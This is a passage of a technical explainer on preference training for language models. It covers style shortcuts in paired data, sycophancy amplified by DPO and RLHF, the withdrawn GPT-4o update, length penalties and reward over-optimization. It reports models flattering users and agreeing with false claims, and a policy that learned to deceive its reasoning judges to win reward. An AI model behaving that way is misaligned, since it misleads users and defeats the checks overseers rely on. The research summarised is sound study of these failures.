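The proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's log-ratio without affecting the others. But a neural network produces all its probabilities from shared parameters, so an update for one answer also changes the probabilities of many others. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply, although "Yes" was not in the pair. In the headings experiment, the model learned to write 81 headings after training on answers that had two or three.

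Even a table would not behave exactly as the theorem states. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5, the rejected one 0.1 and an unseen one 0.4. If training doubles the chosen answer's weight and halves the rejected one's, the three weights add up to 1.45. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lowers the unseen answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.28.

The practical advice that Pan and colleagues draw from the theorem is still sound. If the comparisons include no excellent answers, training does not directly make such answers more likely, and developers must rely on the model to generalise towards them.

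### What else differs between the two answers

Responses that differ in quality always differ in other ways too, and the difference in quality may not consist of what developers expect. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested whether correctness is the important difference in mathematics, using answers that a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote to 3,500 problems. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four datasets: right answers preferred over wrong ones, pairs of right answers, pairs of wrong answers, and wrong answers preferred over right ones. All four raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correctness therefore accounts for at most about a point of the gain. Since even the reversed pairs helped, some of the rest may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

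Training a model to prefer a larger model's answers to a smaller one's can also make it worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports an example using ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to answer questions by searching. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B model's answers to the 3B model's lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had learned different things because they were trained on tasks of different difficulty.

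Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, identify a more general problem. If the same two models write every pair, the policy can learn to tell the models apart by their style. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be how often the model behind the chosen answers and the model behind the rejected ones use some feature, such as bold text. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone will be right with probability:

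$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. In 56% of pairs, only the chosen answer has bold text, so the guess is right. In 38%, both or neither have it, and a coin flip is right half the time. The guess is therefore right in 75% of all pairs, which matches the formula. More data from the same two models won't help, because the difference between their rates stays the same. The policy would learn a tendency to agree with users in the same way if one model had it more strongly.

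When many models write the answers and a judge chooses between them, a model that uses a lot of bold text will sometimes write the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one. If the judge considers only quality, and bold text is unrelated to quality, then guessing the chosen answer from bold text alone will be right 50% of the time. If better models also tend to use more bold text, it will still be more common in chosen answers, so a varied pool of models reduces the problem without always removing it.

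### Single pairs against many models

To test whether this matters in practice, Curci and colleagues took the preference data that OLMo 2's developers had made with many models and a judge. They kept the prompts but had a single pair of models rewrite all the answers, and repeated this with five different pairs. Trained on the original answers, OLMo 2 1B, the model the developers had designed the data for, gained 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks. When it was trained on the rewritten answers, it lost an average of 0.14 points across the five pairs, two of which brought small gains and three small losses.

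Six models from other families showed a similar pattern. On average, they gained 2.2 points when trained on the original data and lost 0.4 when trained on answers by Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Higher learning rates often damaged the models, so the researchers tried lower ones for the single-pair data. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Single-pair data was also suspiciously easy to learn. By the end of training, the models ranked far more of these pairs correctly than pairs from the original data, yet their benchmark scores were lower. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one more than 80% of the time. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias, but other features could distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems. It scored a random chosen answer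 above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

This is strong evidence that the shortcut exists, but weaker evidence that it caused the poor results, since nobody removed the style differences and trained again. The original data also came from more models and was labeled with a judge. To separate these two factors, Curci and colleagues had nine models write the answers and labeled them by the models' benchmark scores, without a judge. Three of the four models trained on this data had a higher average gain than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, but it gained 3.8 from the original data. The variety of models explains part of the difference, and the judge or other features of the original data must explain the rest.

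These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that pairing responses from two Qwen models improved OLMo 2 7B as much as its developers' data did. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the 7B model improved on all four tests on which the 1B model did not. The two experiments differed in model size, in the pairs they used and in the version of the DPO loss, and no one has yet established which of these differences matters.

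### A strong policy and a weak reward model

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of choosing pairs on the same UltraFeedback prompts. They had 30 models answer the prompts and an LLM judge score the answers. Several methods use a reward model that estimates its uncertainty and learns from each new batch of labels. Two methods of their own, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for pairs with a large gap in quality. DRTS draws a random plausible score for each answer and pairs the answers with the highest and lowest scores. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap could plausibly be largest.

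For each dataset, they trained the Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO and tested it on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained an ordinary reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a model identifies the best answer. The table shows gains in points; its third column averages only the first three tests.

| How the pairs were chosen | Policy, all four tests | Policy, without AlpacaEval | Reward model |
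|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |
| Best over worst of all 30 answers | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Random pair | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's original answers | 3.7 | 4.0 | 29.5 |
| UltraFeedback's method, new answers | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| DTS: two answers likely to be best | 2.3 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
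| MaxMinLCB: a likely best answer and a close rival | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23.0 |
| InfoMax: the least certain comparison | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29.7 |

Pairs from only two Qwen models gave the policy its largest average gain. AlpacaEval accounts for 58% of that gain, and without it DRTS leads by less than 0.8 points, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful difference. The two-model pairs still did far better than random pairs on the other three tests, so chat style alone doesn't explain their success.

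The same pairs produced by far the worst reward model. A reward model trained on them only has to recognise which of two Qwen models wrote an answer, which helps little with answers from other models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weakness to a lack of variety, which fits the formula for style. They also found that the two-model data did much worse when they replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO. A developer who wants a reward model, or who may change the loss later, has more reason to use varied answers and a judge.

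Methods that seek out the best answers produced worse policies than random selection. They tend to pair two strong answers, which leaves little difference to learn from. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs. Oh and colleagues, by contrast, found that random selection is hard to beat, but they chose among one model's own answers, which probably differed much less in quality than answers from 30 models.

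### How Olmo 3 combined both kinds of pair

For Olmo 3's Think models, Ettinger and colleagues built size-based pairs, using Qwen3 32B to write the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones, both with their reasoning. They filtered the chosen answers, for example removing those in which the model called itself something other than Olmo. They did not filter the rejected answers, since a mistake there may provide a useful contrast. The final set had 200,000 prompts.

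They relied on two models because ranking by a judge works best with answers from a varied pool, and few open models had their full reasoning available. The Instruct models were not limited in this way, so their set of roughly 260,000 prompts included both pairs based on model size, written with reasoning switched off, and pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

The developers first updated the judged pairs by replacing the older judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and changing the pool of models that wrote the answers, but this made the model worse. They then made the judged pairs "delta-aware" by taking into account the gap between the two answers, and report that the two kinds of pair brought complementary gains. The Instruct set also included 10,000 prompts for synthetic multi-turn conversations.

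Combining the two kinds of pairs should weaken the shortcut that Curci and colleagues describe, because style no longer predicts the label in every pair. They also tested the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairing alone, which changed the average scores of five small models by -0.1 to 0.7 points. Olmo 3 gained much more, even in the Think models, which had no judged pairs. Larger models and long reasoning may make the difference in quality easier to learn, but no experiment has tested this directly.

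The developers also found that training on too many pairs lowered performance, so they tuned the size of the dataset. The same thing happens in the logistic regression example, where the student improves for a while and then starts to learn its teachers' errors.

### Pairs of nearly equal quality

Large datasets contain many pairs of answers that differ little in quality. In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the judge's scores differ by less than one point. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the dataset into three groups by this difference and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the difference, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval.

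There are at least two likely reasons. When the scores are close, the label is more often wrong, and similar answers are more prone to displacement. The chosen answer can still be a good example despite these problems, so the researchers trained with DPO on the clearer pairs first, then used SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs whose scores differed by less than half a point. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval to 14.4%, from 9.4% with ordinary DPO. Discarding the close pairs instead helped less.

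The method is sensitive to the cutoff for using SFT. Using SFT for every pair with a difference below 1 point gave a win rate of 6.5%. Raising the cutoff to 1.5 points lowered the win rate to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. The best version scored lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6% versus 20.4%) but slightly higher on MT-Bench.

A small gap may also do less harm when the chosen answers are good. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, narrowing the gap while keeping the same chosen answers lowered the AlpacaEval score by only about a point. Their reward model uses a different scale from Pang and colleagues' judge, so a gap that counts as small in one experiment may be a clear difference in the other.

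## Unwanted habits learned from comparisons

Training on comparisons reinforces any feature that is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, including features nobody wanted. It can turn a slight bias in the data into a strong habit. A model may learn to agree with users who are wrong, write long answers, overuse certain phrases or exploit flaws in how its answers are judged.

### How a small tilt becomes a habit

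A single comparison, such as the one between the two messages to the neighbour, doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess a preference for names early in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't include this common sense, so it treats every difference as an equally plausible cause.

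Suppose a reward model describes each answer by a list of features and scores it with a list of weights $\theta$. Let $\delta$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. One training step with step size $\eta$ then changes the weights by:

$$\eta\,\sigma(-\theta \cdot \delta)\,\delta$$

Training on a comparison increases the weight of every feature that the chosen answer has more of than the rejected one. If the chosen answer is a friendlier message that also has more exclamation marks, training increases the weight of exclamation marks as well as friendliness.

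Optimization against the reward then enlarges the tilt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that have some feature, and $p'$ the share under the best policy for a score $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Their result amounts to:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{feature}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no feature}\big]}$$

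Both averages are over the reference model's answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 12% of the time, and raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user in 55% of comparisons. If nothing else affects the score, agreeing adds $\log(55/45) = 0.2$ points. The rate of agreement then rises from 12% to 14% with $\beta = 1$, and to 50% with $\beta = 0.1$. If the model were confident of the facts and agreed only 0.1% of the time, the rate would rise to just 0.7% even with $\beta = 0.1$.

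### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues linked it to human comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, as Shapira and colleagues recount.

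Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models also give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

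Researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On prompts where the reward model gave higher scores to agreement, sampling more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic, while on the other prompts it made a correction more likely. Optimization therefore amplified the reward model's existing tendencies. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from.

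One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops the rate of such answers from rising, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of averages in the formula. In the example, it is 0.2 points, the same as the advantage that agreement had. They proved that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

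They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that matches it, whereas an independent rater may not hold that belief. A company that trains on its own users' ratings therefore risks making its model more sycophantic.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

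OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and the company changed its standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating applies to a single answer, like the data for KTO, but such ratings can bias training in the same way as comparisons. OpenAI says that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training without the new reward. The update also changed how the model handled memory and used fresher data, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

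OpenAI's automated tests before release showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it trusted the positive results. A trial that measures which model users like has the same weakness as the training signal, because both reward agreement. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the measured results are good.

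### Sycophancy from data that contains none

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that training on comparisons can make a model sycophantic even when the chosen answers agree with users no more often than the rejected ones. The study used the versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct from each stage of its training.

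The sycophancy test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The answers were then challenged in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook or an expert said otherwise. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 challenges.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Sycophancy rate |
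|---|---|
| SFT | 12% |
| SFT, then DPO on the full preference data | 32% |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs from Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B only | 35% |
| The same Qwen3 pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The rate then stayed about the same through reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

The preference data did not obviously explain the rise. Only 4% of the examples had several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. In those 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the chosen one was simply better. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value, these labels should have taught the model to correct mistakes.

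The difference lay in the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, the larger of the two Qwen3 models wrote the chosen answer and the smaller wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more versions of Olmo, using different pairs of models from three families to rewrite the answers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

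They chose this measure because DPO rewards the ratio between an answer's share of the chosen answers and its share of the rejected ones. When one model writes the chosen answers and another writes the rejected ones, this becomes a ratio between the two writers' habits. But the training data contained almost no users pushing back, so the trained model must have generalised from some difference in ordinary answers, which the experiments don't identify. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect the gap in size or ability between the two writers.

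Blank and colleagues also tested whether the rise in sycophancy came from comparisons or just from learning the larger model's answers. SFT on the chosen answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers accounts for much of the effect. Six other preference losses, including KTO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

The researchers tried to reduce sycophancy by filtering out the examples most responsible for it, which they identified by comparing the model's internal activity before and after DPO. Removing 60,000 examples this way did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior. Training on the 25,000 pairs expected to teach the most sycophancy raised the rate by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs. The signal seems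 to be spread thinly across the data, since about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

Changing which models wrote the answers worked better. When Olmo was trained with DPO on only the other main part of its data, in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from 23 models, sycophancy rose less than half as much. Tülu 3 8B, whose developers also used many models and a judge, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its training data with ones from the two Qwen3 models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. This is a harmful case of the single-pair bias that Curci and colleagues describe, because the habit was harder to see in the data than formatting is. These results support using models with similar sycophancy rates to write the answers, or using a judge with a large pool of models. The study covers only models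 of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of test, so larger models may behave differently.

### How much do people prefer agreement?

Human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than people usually assume, if sycophancy can arise without raters who favour it. To investigate this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for a correction or qualification, because agreement is often right, for instance when a user's claim is true.

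A language model rated how agreeable each answer was on a seven-step scale and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 test cases, its decisions about whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time. In the table, the gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

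| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | +4.1 | -2.3 |

Whether people favoured agreement depended on the claim and the dataset. In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because voters there strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Higher stakes raised the gap from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

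Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain part of the difference. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts and pick whichever answer they like, which fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions. Anthropic's crowdworkers played the role of a user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also contain different mixtures of claims, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

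The researchers call the overall preference weak, but optimization can still make it matter. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in Anthropic's data, more than the 55% in the example above. Much of that preference is for agreement with correct claims, but a model may learn the simpler rule that agreement is good and apply it to false claims too.

They propose recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data before training, so that it doesn't reward agreement when users need correcting. This would help if the labels favoured agreement, but it would probably not have caught the problem in Olmo's data, where the labels already favoured correction.

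LLM judges can add their own bias. The same team searched for 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasis agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The wording of a judge's instructions can therefore matter, but asking for a pleasant quality doesn't always make a model sycophantic.

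### Longer answers

Answer length is easier to measure than sycophancy, and its growth during preference training is well documented. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company built its own general-purpose model, gives a typical example. DPO improved Qwen3 8B's results on chat tests but lengthened its average answer on one of them from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers blame a reward model that preferred long answers. But growth isn't inevitable. Banerjee and colleagues found that models wrote much shorter answers after training on synthetic comparisons than after training on human ones.

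A longer answer may be better, so developers can't treat every extra token as a fault. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward creates a new shortcut, in which the policy gets a higher total by giving very short answers. Suppose a good answer of 800 tokens has a reward of 0.8 and a useless one of 50 tokens has a reward of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens, the good answer's total is 0 and the useless one's is 0.05, so training favors the useless answer.

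Their alternative multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the policy's current answers to that prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and only these two answers, the good one keeps a reward of 0.41 and the useless one gets 0.09. Being short doesn't help an answer with no merit, because there is no reward to multiply. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a penalty lowered the underlying reward at every strength they tried, while multiplying kept the gains of ordinary reinforcement learning and used far fewer tokens. The company's developers also chose a multiplier, based on the length of a much larger model's answer, and combined it with a stronger KL penalty.

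Correcting for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models, trained on data designed to remove the preference for long answers, prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports a similar reversal in the policy itself. On a set of human comparisons, a length-corrected version of DPO removed 77% to 89% of the extra length DPO had added, but left a slight preference for the shorter answer. For the larger of the two models tested, methods that produced longer answers got higher ratings from the judge, so the ratings can't show whether the shorter answers were actually worse.

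Successfully correcting one unwanted habit can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open factual questions. Its score on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The model apparently started gaining reward by sounding confident when it could no longer do so by writing more.

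Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected. Lamparth and colleagues proved that all three can produce the same results on such a test, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. A new bias or an overcorrection appears only in the answers the policy writes after training, which differ from those in the test. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend optimizing at least two models against the corrected reward and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their answers together.

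### Turns of phrase

Preferences can also favour particular phrases. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied phrases that contrast two ideas and found that "rather than" was about seven times as frequent in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models used it even more when asked to write papers from real titles and abstracts.

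To see whether preferences could be responsible, they measured how each phrase changed the odds that raters chose an answer in four datasets, after controlling for length. A value above 1 means answers with the phrase won more often.

| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
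| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

An odds ratio of 1.37 would raise an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 58%. All four groups of judges favoured "not only X but Y", and all but UltraFeedback's GPT-4 favoured "rather than". Both LLM judges disfavoured the plain "not X but Y", which is often called a mark of machine writing. Answers with these phrases may also have been better in other ways, so the odds ratios don't prove that the phrases themselves caused judges to prefer an answer.

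In a more controlled test, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from real papers and had four reward models score each one as written, with its "rather than" clause deleted, and with that clause replaced by another of the same length. Every model scored the original highest on average. For all four, more than half of the gain over the deleted version came from having any clause there, so length accounted for much of the apparent preference for "rather than".

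None of this shows that comparison training made the phrases spread. When the researchers had versions of Tülu 3 8B write papers, "rather than" was no more common in the final model than after SFT. In papers based on abstracts from 2026, it appeared 0.44 times per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 in the final model. This small test of one model is the most direct evidence, and it counts against comparison training as the cause. The researchers suspect the cause is the preference data and goals of commercial models, which aren't public.

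If they are right, part of the cause is that a choice between two single answers can't record how annoying a habit becomes with repetition. A rater who sees a contrast once may take it for careful thinking, but readers get annoyed when they meet it several times on a page and again in the next document. Banning a phrase may not help. When GPT-6 revised its papers, it used "rather than" less and "X, not Y" more.

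### When the judge's score keeps rising

Each of these habits exploits one weakness in a judge. With enough training, a policy can also learn to exploit weaknesses that nobody has identified. This leads to reward over-optimization, in which the policy's score from the judge keeps rising while real quality falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens as a policy is trained against a learned reward model. Measuring real quality throughout training would have required many human judgments, so the paper used one reward model as a stand-in for people. The stand-in labeled comparisons, other reward models learned from those labels, and policies were trained against the learned models. As training went on, a policy's score from its own reward model kept rising, but its score from the stand-in eventually fell.

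A small example shows why the two scores can part. Suppose 90% of a reference model's answers are ordinary, with a score of 0 from the judge and a true quality of 0. Another 9.9% are good and get 1 on both. The remaining 0.1% are bad answers that the judge mistakenly loves, giving them 2 although their true quality is -1. The best policy under a KL penalty then depends on the penalty's strength:

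| $\beta$ | Share of good answers | Share of bad answers the judge loves | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | -0.99 |

At first, the policy raises its score mostly by writing more good answers, because the bad ones are rare. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring answers take over, however rare they were at the start. Developers who saw only the judge's score would think training was still improving the model. Shapira and colleagues note the same risk for sycophancy, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can dominate under strong optimization even when corrections score higher on average.

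### Judges that reason before scoring

One possible defence is a judge that writes out its reasoning before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like that of Gao and colleagues. The reference judge, a strong open model called gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They then used each small judge to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

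The policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the pattern from 2022. Most eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and the reference judge. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly. The Llama 3.1 8B policy scored well because it had learned to write answers that deceived the judges, and it did so consistently in the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected. They had seen similar tricks in early experiments and had written the reference judge's instructions to guard against them. Further changes to the instructions didn't help.

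The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, a public chat benchmark with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, also learned to deceive. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both.

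An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted how the policies trained with each judge turned out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Giving the larger judge detailed criteria for each prompt, written by the reference judge, raised its score to 89.7, but the reference judge still came to rate the policies trained with it poorly.

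How the reasoning judges had learned to reason mattered more. The successful ones had first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning, while those that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning produced the familiar rise and fall. Longer reasoning also helped, and the best judges wrote about 980 tokens before each score. Imitation may have given the small judges the reference judge's blind spots along with its standards, so that a policy trained to satisfy one also satisfied the other. If so, a second language model is a weak check on the first when the two have learned from each other. The researchers discovered the deception only by reading the answers themselves.

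## Measuring whether responses improved

After comparison training, a developer needs to find out whether the model's answers improved and whether the comparisons caused the improvement. A single win rate isn't enough to answer both questions, because it depends on the baseline, the prompts and the judge, and it doesn't capture some changes that users would notice.

### Three models and a set of new users

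The smallest useful test compares three models: the SFT checkpoint from which comparison training started, the same checkpoint after further SFT on the chosen answers, and the model trained on the comparisons. All three answer the same prompts, which come from users whose requests never appeared in training. Each part of the test rules out an alternative explanation for a gain.

| Part of the test | Explanation it removes |
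|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint as the baseline | The gain came from the base model or the earlier demonstrations |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | The gain came from extra training, new prompts or better example answers |
| Prompts from new users | The model learned the requests and habits of particular users |

InstructGPT's developers tested on new customers in this way, and also brought in labelers who had produced no training data.

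The second model matters most when a strong model wrote the chosen answers. In one experiment on news summaries, Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write the chosen summaries and used the dataset's reference summaries as the rejected ones. Llama-3.1-8B beat the reference summaries 83% of the time after SFT on the chosen summaries, and 79% of the time after SFT and then DPO on the pairs. For Olmo 3 7B, DPO raised the figure only from 71% to 72%. Without the SFT results, the Llama model's 79% would look like a success for DPO, because a Llama model tuned only on Reddit summaries won 36% of the time. Developers should tune the SFT-only control as carefully as the comparison-trained model, since a badly chosen learning rate for the control would make comparisons look more useful than they are.

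A fourth model, trained on the same pairs with random labels, is easy to add because the pairs already exist. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) included such a baseline in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. If a model improves as much with random labels as with real ones, it learned nothing from the preferences. This is a real possibility, since in one experiment on mathematics even reversed labels raised the score.

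A public benchmark can become unreliable if its questions are in the training data, and new users don't prevent this. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for long runs of text that Olmo 3's post-training data shared with 15 test sets. Nine sets overlapped by 2% or less. The other six, including IFEval and some of the mathematics and coding tests, overlapped by 7% to 30%.

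### The error in a win rate

For a win rate $w$ on $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% margin is:

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 55% on 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the true rate is plausibly between about 52% and 58%. That is good evidence of an improvement, though it could be very small. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, so with only 250 prompts the margin would be 6.2 points, and the same 55% would be consistent with no improvement.

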